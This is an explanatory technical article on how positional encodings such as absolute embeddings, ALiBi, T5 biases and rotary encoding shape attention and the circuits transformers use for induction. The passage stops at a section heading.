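# How rotary and other positional encodings affect information flow and induction in transformer attention

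## What does an attention head do, and what is induction?

A transformer is the type of neural network used for most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Information moves between tokens only through a component called attention, which compares vectors and depends little on their order. Designers therefore usually supply the order separately, with a positional encoding. Some encodings add a vector for each position to the network's input, which makes it available to every later component. Rotary encoding (RoPE) instead rotates the vectors that attention compares, by angles proportional to their positions, and adds nothing to the input.

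The choice of positional encoding affects which algorithms a model can use. Much of the research on this effect concerns induction, in which a model continues a sequence that has already appeared once in the text.

### One token through an attention layer

Take "man" in "dog bites man", and suppose that each word is one token. The model first replaces the token with a vector, its embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: every layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of layer $\ell$ on the stream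 $h$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attn is the attention layer, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both formulas omit layer normalisation, which for most purposes amounts to a rescaling. Because layers only add to the stream, what one component adds stays there until another cancels it. A position vector added at the input can therefore still influence a head in a late layer.

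An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's residual stream $x_i$ by three weight matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. These are short vectors, often with 64 or 128 entries. To update "man", the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token $j$ and divides by the square root of the vectors' length:

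$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

This score is the attention logit. A causal mask then discards the logits for all tokens later than $i$, because a model trained to predict the next token could otherwise copy it. The softmax function exponentiates the remaining logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. If "man" has a logit of 2 for "dog", 0 for "bites" and 1 for itself, the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head averages the three value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ to bring it back to full length, and adds the result to the residual stream of "man".

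### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The query and key matrices affect the outcome only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore merge the four into two. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, sets where the head attends:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, sets what the head moves from there. With $A_{ij}$ for the attention weights, the head adds

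$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to token $i$. One can study the two circuits separately. Run the model once and record the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen, and the head's output becomes a linear function of its input. A position vector in the residual stream passes through both circuits, while rotary encoding modifies only the first.

In the first layer of a model that adds no position vectors, the stream contains only token embeddings, so one can multiply each circuit out into a table over the whole vocabulary. The QK table lists how strongly each token attends to every other token. The OV table lists how much attention to a given token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues summarised the OV tables by their eigenvalues.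 A head that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, because a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own probability. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads. They treat the measure as strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some tokens when the head attends to them.

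### What attention misses about word order

In these formulas, only the mask depends on a token's position. Without the mask, the token "man" has the same query in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" and is compared with the same three keys, so it gets the same three logits in a different order. A weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms, so the head adds the same vector to "man" in both sentences. The same is true of the other two words. The MLP processes each token separately, so the next layer also starts from the same three vectors in both sentences, and this continues through the last layer. Both sentences therefore produce the same set of vectors, and the model cannot represent who bit whom.

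*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the general statement. If the matrix $P$ reorders the rows of the input $X$, then

$$\mathrm{SelfAttention}(PX) = P \cdot \mathrm{SelfAttention}(X).$$

Reordering the tokens with a permutation matrix $P$ turns the queries and keys into $PQ$ and $PK$, so the logits $S$ become $PSP^\top$. The softmax acts on each row separately and preserves this form, giving $PAP^\top$. Multiplying by the reordered values $PV$ gives $PAV$, because $P^\top P$ is the identity. The outputs are therefore reordered in the same way as the inputs, a property called permutation equivariance.

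The causal mask makes attention sensitive to token order, as Tsai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Transformer Dissection*. With the mask, "man" attends to three tokens in "dog bites man" and only to itself in "man bites dog", so its output generally differs. The mask alone therefore provides some information about order, and *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) raises the question of whether a masked model needs an explicit positional encoding at all. Researchers have trained masked models without one, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) describes.

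However, a single masked layer only separates earlier tokens from later ones. It does not capture the order of the earlier tokens, so the last word of "dog bites man" gets the same output as the last word of "bites dog man". A second layer can distinguish the two sequences because the first layer's output for "dog" depends on whether "bites" came before it.

### The induction task

Suppose a text mentions someone called Mira Tolland, a name absent from the model's training data, and the word "Mira" appears again a page later. A reader expects "Tolland" to follow. Statistics learned in training about which words tend to follow "Mira" don't help here, so the model has to use the context. More generally, the text contains A B … A, and the task is to predict B.

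A model's predictions improve as the text goes on, even though its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Induction is about the simplest case, and it can be traced through the weights of a small model. One test for it uses a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and then repeated in full. The tokens are unpredictable the first time through, but every token in the repeat can be predicted, and only from the earlier copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this test because it excludes a simpler strategy, found in one-layer models, in which a head copies whatever earlier token would plausibly come next in ordinary prose. Because random tokens resemble nothing in the training data, a head's score on them shows what the head can do but doesn't measure how much the model relies on it in normal text.

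### Previous-token heads, induction heads and composition

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token immediately before the current one, whatever that token is. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. When a token A appears a second time, the head attends to the token that followed the first A (prefix matching) and raises that token's score in the model's prediction (copying). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) found both types in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 (layer first, then head) had the highest previous-token scores, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were induction heads.

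The definition concerns only behaviour, so a model can implement induction in more than one way, and an induction head can also do other things. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the random-token test and also attended to the matching word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe separate concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or meanings. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it verbatim.

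A head in the first layer cannot perform induction on its own. Its attention logit for B depends on the two tokens it compares and perhaps on their positions, and B's residual stream does not yet contain information about the token before it. An induction head therefore needs to use the output of an earlier head, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. In K-composition, the earlier head's output goes into the later head's keys, and in Q-composition it goes into the queries. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the output goes into the values, so the later head passes on information that the earlier one has already moved. For example, two previous-token heads chained this way move information from two tokens back. The usual induction circuit uses K-composition with a previous-token head, though the circuit can also use Q-composition if the model has position vectors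 in its residual stream.

The weights give a rough measure of composition. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, Elhage and colleagues compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F},$$

where the double bars denote the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), and subtract the value expected for random matrices. Their first diagram of a two-layer model showed just one earlier head feeding the induction heads. It contained a software error. The corrected version kept that connection and revealed more composition elsewhere: two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

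Olsson and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a key has to include the preceding token. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend every token's key with the previous token's key. One-layer models normally show little in-context learning and no induction heads, but with this change they acquired the missing in-context learning.

In a comment published alongside that work, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research also replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. He measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this restored. Exact previous-token attention restored 99% for the previous-token head, so "attends to the previous token" is a nearly complete description of it. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, restored about 65%. Matching on the last two tokens as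 well raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is stronger for small attention-only models than for large models. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 within a narrow window early in training, just as induction heads formed. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, and they describe their overall case as preliminary and indirect.

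### Ablation, patching and probing

Ablation removes a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, and measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop is evidence that the model relied on the component for those inputs. A small drop is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer increased the effect of another. The choice of replacement also matters, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares zeros and averages as different doses of the same intervention.

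Olsson and colleagues mostly froze the attention weights of later heads when they ablated a head. This can give misleading results about induction, because a previous-token head contributes to induction by changing those weights, and freezing them hides its effect.

In activation patching, which is more selective, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs and copies chosen internal activations from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) applied a version of this across training, adding the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model to an untrained copy.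 This raised the highest prefix-matching score among the later heads from 0.076 to 0.122. Patching traces only the difference between the two runs, and Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice of metric and corrupted input can change the conclusion.

Probing trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as a token's position, from the model's internal vectors. Success shows that the information is available there, but not that any later head uses it, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe may succeed by picking up a correlated property instead. Researchers guard against part of this with control tasks, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews. A probe can solve these tasks only by memorising, so a high score on them suggests that its accuracy reflects its own capacity to learn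 rather than information in the vectors. A probe that reads position from the residual stream of a rotary model would show that position information had entered it, but testing whether attention depends on that information would require an ablation or a patch.

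## Where does each positional encoding enter, and which projections can read it?

A positional encoding can enter at four places: the residual stream, the inputs to the query and key projections, the queries and keys themselves, or the attention logits. The entry point determines which of a head's projections contain position information. A head can use position in the queries, keys or logits to choose which token to attend to, but it can copy position to another token only if position reaches the values.

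Let $m$ be the position of the attending token and $n$ the position of the token it attends to, so the offset is $m-n$. Let $e_m$ be the embedding of the token at position $m$, and $d$ the length of a head's queries and keys.

### Absolute embeddings in the residual stream

Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017, added a position vector $p_m$ to each token embedding before the first layer. The residual stream therefore starts as

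$$x_m = e_m + p_m.$$

Their vector consists of sines and cosines. *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the sine formula for the even entries, and a cosine of the same angle fills the odd ones:

$$p_{m,2i} = \sin\!\left(\frac{m}{10000^{2i/d_{\text{model}}}}\right), \qquad p_{m,2i+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{m}{10000^{2i/d_{\text{model}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the length of the residual stream. Each sine-cosine pair is like a clock hand with its own speed, fast for small $i$ and slow for large $i$, and the hands together identify the position. Many later models, including GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position instead, as Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues recount in *LeRoPE* (2026).

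Substituting $e + p$ into the first layer's logit gives four terms:

$$\sqrt{d}\; s_{mn} = \underbrace{e_m^\top W_{QK}\, e_n}_{\text{word–word}} + \underbrace{e_m^\top W_{QK}\, p_n}_{\text{word–place}} + \underbrace{p_m^\top W_{QK}\, e_n}_{\text{place–word}} + \underbrace{p_m^\top W_{QK}\, p_n}_{\text{place–place}}.$$

The word–place term can make a particular word attend to a particular position, such as the start of the text, regardless of which token is there. A previous-token head needs the place–place term, because only that term compares two positions.

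Nothing in the formula makes the place–place term depend on the offset alone, but a model can learn weights that do. Elhage and colleagues point out that moving a sinusoidal vector along by one position is the same as multiplying it by a fixed rotation matrix $T$, so that $p_{n+1} = T p_n$. If $W_{QK}$ acts as $T$ on the position vectors, the place–place term becomes

$$p_m^\top p_{n+1} = \sum_i \cos\big((m-n-1)\,\theta_i\big), \qquad \theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d_{\text{model}}}.$$

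Every cosine equals 1 when $n = m-1$, so the head attends most to the previous token. With other weights, the same term can favour a fixed position, or give an offset of 1 different scores at positions 10 and 500.

The value projection reads the same vector as the query and key projections, so a head that attends to position $n$ moves $W_{OV}e_n + W_{OV}p_n$. This sum carries information about both the word and its position, unless $W_{OV}$ maps the position vectors to nearly zero.

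### Position for queries and keys only

Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, wanted a model to reuse vectors that it had already computed for an earlier stretch of text. Position vectors in the residual stream get in the way, because a token that stood near the end of one stretch has to serve near the beginning of the next, and its stored vector still contains the old position. Their solution keeps $p$ out of the residual stream and adds it in every layer, to the inputs of the query and key projections alone:

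$$q_m = W_Q(x_m + p_m), \qquad k_n = W_K(x_n + p_n), \qquad v_n = W_V x_n.$$

Suppose the model processes three tokens at a time. When it processes tokens seven to nine of a text, it uses the stored vectors for tokens four to six as context. In this pass, the stored tokens get the position vectors for 1, 2 and 3, and the new tokens get the position vectors for 4, 5 and 6. The stored vectors need no correction because no position vectors were added to them before they were stored.

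In the first layer, the logit has the same four terms as with ordinary absolute embeddings, so a head can produce the same attention patterns. Only the values differ, because they contain no position vectors. A head's output is a weighted sum of these values, so it passes no position vector to later layers. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes that the model therefore has to add position again in each layer. The output can still depend on word order because position helps set the weights.

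Elhage and colleagues used a mechanism of this kind in their small models, adding sinusoids immediately before multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The induction heads they traced therefore formed without position vectors in the residual stream. The researchers note that this design rules out algorithms that copy and modify positions and, unlike rotary encoding, does not distort the QK matrices.

### Biases on the logit

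T5, a model that Raffel and colleagues released in 2019, leaves queries, keys and values without position and adds a number to the logit:

$$s_{mn} = \frac{q_m \cdot k_n}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{m-n}.$$

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, use this form for both T5 and ALiBi. T5 learns a table of biases indexed by offset. ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases and the proposal of *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), learns nothing here and subtracts a penalty proportional to the offset:

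$$b_{m-n} = -a\,(m-n),$$

with a fixed slope $a$.

Adding $b$ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by $e^b$ before normalisation. With a slope of 0.5, ALiBi multiplies the weight of the previous token by about 0.61 and that of a token ten places back by about 0.007. A distant token can still receive the most attention if its content match is strong enough to make up for the penalty.

An earlier scheme by Shaw and colleagues (2018) is intermediate between adding a bias and fully changing the keys. As *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes it, the model learns a vector $a_{m-n}$ for each offset up to some maximum and adds it to the key. The logit then includes $q_m \cdot a_{m-n}$, a bias that varies with the attending token but not with the attended one. T5's table simplifies this by using one number per offset instead of a vector.

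### Rotary encoding

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed rotating the queries and keys. Take one pair of coordinates from a query and picture it as an arrow in a plane. Rotary encoding turns the arrow of a token at position $m$ by the angle $m\theta$, which means multiplying it by

$$\rho(m\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

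Rotary encoding rotates the key in the same way as the query, using the key's own position. Rotating a vector changes its direction but not its length, a property that *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) emphasises. The dot product of two vectors depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. If both tokens move 100 places along, both vectors turn by an extra $100\theta$, so the angle between them and their dot product stay the same.

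A whole query has $d/2$ such pairs, each with its own rotary frequency $\theta_i$. The matrix $R(m)$ contains the corresponding blocks $\rho(m\theta_i)$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two facts about rotations then give the result. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so $R(m)^\top = R(-m)$, and successive rotations add up, so $R(-m)R(n) = R(n-m)$. Therefore

$$\big(R(m)q\big)^\top \big(R(n)k\big) = q^\top R(m)^\top R(n)\,k = q^\top R(n-m)\,k.$$

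The two absolute positions have cancelled and only their difference remains.

EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* derives the same formula for one pair in the opposite direction, starting from the requirement that the product depend on positions only through $m-n$. Setting $m = n$ shows that the arrows' lengths can stay the same at every position. Comparing neighbouring positions shows that each step along the text must add the same angle, so if position 0 adds no angle, position $m$ adds $m\theta$.

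With the weight matrices written out, as Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, does, the logit before scaling is

$$x_m^\top\, W_Q^\top R(n-m)\, W_K\, x_n.$$

The rotation sits between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, so a rotary head has a different QK matrix for each offset instead of one fixed QK circuit. In the first layer, describing how strongly every token attends to every other token therefore takes a separate table for each offset. The OV circuit is still the single matrix $W_O W_V$.

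### Frequencies and wavelengths

The frequencies follow a geometric series,

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1,$$

where the base $b$ is typically 10,000. *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (2023) defines the wavelength of a pair as $2\pi/\theta_i$, the number of tokens over which the pair makes one full turn. In a head with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair has a frequency of 1 and a wavelength of about 6.3 tokens. Each further pair has a wavelength about 15% longer than the one before. The pair halfway along ($i = 32$) turns once in about 630 tokens, and the slowest turns once in about 54,000. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 41 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn, while the other 23 never do. Raising the base lengthens every wavelength except the shortest.

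Rotary implementations differ in which coordinates they pair. In the two that EleutherAI prints, Mesh Transformer JAX pairs neighbouring coordinates, while GPT-NeoX pairs each coordinate in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. The choice doesn't affect what a model can learn, but anyone looking for a particular frequency in a weight matrix needs to know which layout the model uses.

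### A worked example

A head with only four coordinates and a base of 10,000 has exactly two frequencies, 1 and 0.01. Let the query and the key both be $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ before rotation. When query and key are equal, the product reduces to a sum of cosines, one for each pair, weighted by that pair's squared length. Here both lengths are 1, so

$$q^\top R(n-m)\,k = \cos(m-n) + \cos\big(0.01\,(m-n)\big).$$

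| Offset | Fast pair (frequency 1) | Slow pair (frequency 0.01) | Logit before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.96 |

At offset 3, the fast pair's arrows point in almost opposite directions and cancel the slow pair's contribution. By offset 6, the fast pair has nearly completed a turn and its arrows line up again, while the slow pair has barely moved.

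With the query at position 4 and the key at position 3, the rotated query is about $(-0.65, -0.76, 1.00, 0.04)$ and the rotated key is about $(-0.99, 0.14, 1.00, 0.03)$. At positions 104 and 103, they become about $(-0.95, -0.32, 0.51, 0.86)$ and $(-0.78, 0.62, 0.51, 0.86)$. Both vectors change, but their dot product is 1.54 in each case because the absolute positions cancel.

Su and colleagues list decay in the dependency between tokens as distance grows among the useful properties of rotary encoding. In the example, however, the logit rises from 0.01 to 1.96 between offsets 3 and 6. This is possible because the mathematical argument for decay concerns an upper bound on the logit, and individual logits can rise even as that bound falls. Wendler also notes that rotary encoding does not generally favour recent tokens, though it does with certain query and key weights. ALiBi's penalty, by contrast,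 always grows with distance.

Since the rotation adds nothing to the residual stream, the model has to apply it in every layer. EleutherAI puts the extra running time at 1–3% in an optimised implementation. Its early comparisons help explain why the method spread. In models with about 1.4 billion parameters, the final validation loss was 2.173 with rotary encoding, 2.223 with T5's biases and 2.240 with learned absolute embeddings. The training runs were short, at about 8 billion tokens, and the comparisons don't separate the effect of the rotation from that of keeping position out of the values.

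### No explicit encoding

A model with no positional encoding starts from $x_m = e_m$ and uses the plain logit, $x_m^\top W_{QK}\, x_n / \sqrt{d}$. For a given query, a first-layer head therefore gives the same logit to every copy of a token that the causal mask leaves visible, regardless of distance. This model is equivalent to a rotary model with every frequency set to zero, since $R(n-m)$ is then always the identity matrix.

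### What each projection can read

The table gives the direct access of each scheme, meaning what the encoding itself puts into each quantity.

| Scheme | Query | Key | Value | Logit | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute embeddings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through query and key | Yes |
| Shortformer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through query and key | No |
| T5 bias | No | No | No | Yes, learned number per offset | No |
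| ALiBi | No | No | No | Yes, fixed penalty per offset | No |
| Rotary encoding | Yes, by rotation | Yes, by rotation | No | Yes, offset only | No |
| No explicit encoding | No | No | No | No (mask only) | No |

Under rotary encoding, a rotated query changes with absolute position, as the vectors in the worked example show, and a probe trained on rotated queries could probably recover the position. The head can't use this information, because it only multiplies the rotated query by rotated keys, and the absolute positions cancel in that product. Recovering position from a rotated query is therefore not evidence that attention depends on absolute position.

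The value column matters most for the algorithms a model can build. *Translution* (2025) describes rotary encoding as rotating the queries and keys but leaving the value as the product of the token's vector and the value matrix. The rotation therefore affects the head's output only through the attention weights. Position influences where the head copies a value from, but is not part of the value.

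In the text about Mira Tolland, a first-layer head might attend fully from some later token to "Tolland" at position 40. With absolute embeddings, the later token receives $W_{OV}e_{\text{Tolland}} + W_{OV}p_{40}$, and a head in the next layer could use the second term to attend to position 40 or a position next to it. With rotary encoding, the later token receives only $W_{OV}e_{\text{Tolland}}$, which would be the same vector if the name were at position 400, so it gives the next layer the name but not its position.

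This is exact only for the first layer. From the second layer on, $x_n$ includes the outputs of earlier heads, whose attention depended on word order, so positional information can reach the residual stream indirectly. The same qualification applies to every "No" in the value and residual-stream columns.

### Adding a bias and rotating a query

Gu and colleagues divide encodings into additive and multiplicative ones. They describe both with Toeplitz matrices, which have the same entry all along each diagonal. A table of logits in which only the offset matters has this form, because all pairs of tokens with a given offset lie on one diagonal. T5 and ALiBi add a Toeplitz matrix of biases to the content logits. Rotary encoding instead multiplies content terms by factors that depend on the offset. Written out for each coordinate pair,

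$$s_{mn} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i \lVert q^{(i)} \rVert\, \lVert k^{(i)} \rVert \cos\big(\varphi_i + (m-n)\,\theta_i\big),$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the angle from the key's arrow to the query's arrow before rotation. The two tokens determine the lengths and the starting angle, and the offset changes the angle from there.

A single rotary head can prefer some tokens when they are near and others when they are further away, which a bias alone cannot make a head do. If a bias is 1 lower at offset 3 than at offset 1, moving any token from offset 1 to offset 3 lowers its logit by 1. With a single rotary pair of frequency 1 and the query $(1,0)$, a token with the key $(1,0)$ has a product of 0.54 at offset 1 and −0.99 at offset 3, while a token with the key $(-1,0)$ has −0.54 and 0.99. The same move therefore lowers the first token's product by 1.53 and raises the second's by the same amount.

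A positional bias has the advantage of affecting the attention score even when the query is zero, whereas a rotation affects it only if the query and key are both nonzero in the relevant pair of dimensions. To attend to a fixed offset regardless of the tokens, a rotary head therefore needs queries and keys that each contain a component common to all tokens.

Gu and colleagues class absolute embeddings as additive, although the word–place and place–word terms mix content with position. They call these cross-terms the only way content can interact with relative position in an additive scheme. But each cross-term contains only one of the two positions, so neither alone can depend on the distance between the tokens. A first-layer head with absolute embeddings can readily learn "this word attends to the start of the text", but it has no equally direct way to learn "this word attends three places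 back and that word attends one place back".

To test the contrast, they trained six-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the first, each sequence contained two trigger words from a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, and the model had to classify the distance between them. The rotary model learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy, followed by the model with absolute embeddings. ALiBi did poorly, and the models with T5 biases or no encoding failed entirely. In the second task, the model had to count trigger words, so position was irrelevant. The models with T5 biases or no encoding did well, and the rotary model came close to them. ALiBi did worst.

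The results on distance agree with the prediction, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplication. The model must output the distance, so it has to turn an offset into something the last layer can read, as well as choose where to attend. Absolute embeddings may have come second because they put position in the value vectors, so a head can copy the location of one trigger word to the other. That benefit would come from where position enters the model, and would be little evidence about the effect of addition. Gu and colleagues also report that one early head takes over most of the positional processing as a side effect of rotary training, which is relevant to which circuits models learn.

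### Partial rotary encoding

Partial rotary encoding rotates only some of a head's coordinates and leaves the others as they are. The logit before scaling then splits into two parts,

$$q_{\text{rot}}^\top R(n-m)\, k_{\text{rot}} + q_{\text{fixed}}^\top k_{\text{fixed}},$$

and the second part compares content in the same way at every distance. A head can use either part or both. Values remain free of position, as in full rotary encoding.

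There are two ways to rotate only part of a head. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) rotate the first K% of each head's dimensions in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*. Barbero and colleagues (2024) proposed p-RoPE. As Karypis and colleagues define it, p-RoPE keeps the fastest fraction $p$ of the usual frequencies and sets the rest to zero, so $p = 1$ gives full rotary encoding and $p = 0$ gives no explicit encoding. The two methods can leave a head with different frequencies. Rotating a quarter of the coordinates, with the whole series of frequencies spread over them, leaves the head with both fast and slow pairs but fewer of each, while p-RoPE at $p = 0.25$ leaves it with only fast ones.

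Published models vary widely in the share of dimensions they rotate. Khan and colleagues list GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia at 25%, Phi-2 at 40%, Nemotron-4-340B and GLM-4.5 at 50%, and the LLaMA series and most Qwen models at 100%. Qwen3-Next returned to 25%, which its developers say improves performance on sequences longer than those in training. There was little evidence for the early choice of 25%. Khan and colleagues inferred from public logs that it came from a model with 124 million parameters trained on 82 million tokens.

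In their own experiments, they trained models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, rotating from 0% to 100% of the dimensions. Models that rotated 10% or more ended with nearly the same loss as fully rotary models. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model, whose heads have 64 dimensions, 10% is only about three coordinate pairs. Models that rotated a single pair ended with a higher loss, close to that of models with no positional encoding. At a sequence length of 8,192, the 10% model began to fall slightly behind those with 25% or more.

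Models with no rotation were also sometimes unstable. In one LLaMA-style run at a length of 8,192, the loss rose suddenly and did not recover. The same happened under several random seeds in Pythia-style models, which run attention and MLP in parallel. Normalising the queries and keys removed these spikes, but the models without rotation still had a higher loss than those with it. Instability therefore explains the failed runs but not the remaining gap, which is consistent with the models needing some explicit position information in their queries and keys.

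## How does the encoding change the ways a transformer can perform induction?

Attention heads can perform induction in two known ways, one of which requires the value vectors to carry positional information. Suppose "Mira" is token 5, "Tolland" is token 6, and "Mira" appears again as token 20. To predict "Tolland" next, a head at position 20 has to attend to position 6. But the second "Mira" resembles the token at position 5, one place too early.

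The K-composition algorithm closes this gap by giving token 6 information about the token before it, while the pointer algorithm gives token 20 the location of the first A.

### The K-composition algorithm

In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5 and copies A's embedding. Leaving out any position vectors and the output of other heads, the residual stream of B becomes

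$$x_6 = e_B + W_{OV}^{(1)} e_A.$$

In the second layer, an induction head builds its query at position 20 from A and its key at position 6 from $x_6$. The logit before scaling has two terms:

$$e_A^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}\, e_B \;+\; e_A^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_A.$$

The term on the left compares A with B, which does little to help induction. The term on the right compares A with the token that came before B. If the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ roughly preserves token embeddings, this term is large when the two tokens are the same and near zero when they are unrelated. Position 6 therefore gets a high score, but position 5 doesn't because its key contains whatever came before the first "Mira".

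The induction head then copies from $x_6$, which now contains both words. Its OV circuit has to read B's own embedding and ignore the copy of A, or the model would predict "Mira" again.

The algorithm uses position only once, to determine where the previous-token head attends. The heads copy only token identities, and the induction head needs no positional information. In principle, the same weights would work if the second "Mira" were token 2,000.

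### The pointer algorithm

The pointer algorithm looks for the earlier A and then moves one place forward. In the first layer, a head at position 20 attends to position 5 because the tokens match. Token 20 also matches itself, so the head needs some way to avoid its own position, such as a low place–place score at offset 0. It then copies

$$W_{OV}^{(1)}(e_A + p_5),$$

and token 20 now has a record of where the first A stood.

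In the second layer, the head forms its query from the copied position vector and its keys from the position vectors of the earlier tokens. If the weights of the two heads together apply the one-place rotation $T$ to the copied sinusoidal vector, the score for position $n$ contains

$$(T p_5)^\top p_n = p_6^\top p_n = \sum_i \cos\big((n-6)\,\theta_i\big),$$

which is largest at $n = 6$. The head attends there and copies B.

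Elhage and colleagues compare position vectors to addresses for tokens. In programming, a pointer is a variable that stores the address of an item in memory, and adding 1 to it gives the address of the next item. Researchers therefore call the step from $p_5$ to $p_6$ pointer arithmetic. The circuit uses Q-composition.

### Which step fails when position is absent from the values

In a rotary model, the pointer algorithm's first-layer head can still attend from position 20 to position 5, since it only has to match two tokens. But it copies $W_{OV}^{(1)} e_A$, which adds no new information because token 20 is also an A.

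The second-layer head fails as a result. Rotary attention depends on the offset, so the query at position 20 must favour an offset of 14 to reach position 6. If the first A had been at position 12, the query would have to favour an offset of 7 to reach position 13. In both cases the residual stream at position 20 contains the same two vectors, $e_A$ and $W_{OV}^{(1)} e_A$, so the head produces the same query. No choice of second-layer weights can make this query favour the right offset in both texts.

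The Shortformer design fails at the same step, because its position vectors never enter the values. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of both circuits, explains that Q-composition needs the first head's OV circuit to move the position vector. Elhage and colleagues note more generally that the second algorithm is available to models with position embeddings in the residual stream, "unlike rotary attention".

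| Scheme | Can a first-layer head attend one token back? | Can a first-layer head copy a position? | Algorithms directly available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute embeddings | Yes | Yes | K-composition and pointer |
| Shortformer | Yes | No | K-composition |
| Rotary encoding | Yes | No | K-composition |
| T5 bias | Yes | No | K-composition |
| ALiBi | Approximately | No | K-composition, with a blurred first step |
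| No explicit encoding | No | No | Neither |

ALiBi blurs the first step of induction because its penalty is smallest for the current token and grows linearly with distance. Suppose a head avoids its own token by scoring self-matches low and scores all other tokens equally before the penalty. With a slope of 0.5, the previous token gets only about 39% of the attention in a long text, and earlier tokens share the rest. A steeper slope would give the previous token a larger share.

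The table covers only the positional information that the encoding supplies directly. A model could in theory recover position another way, such as from the causal mask, and use it in a pointer. *Induction heads—illustrated* mentions this possibility but reports no evidence for it.

### K-composition in a two-layer model

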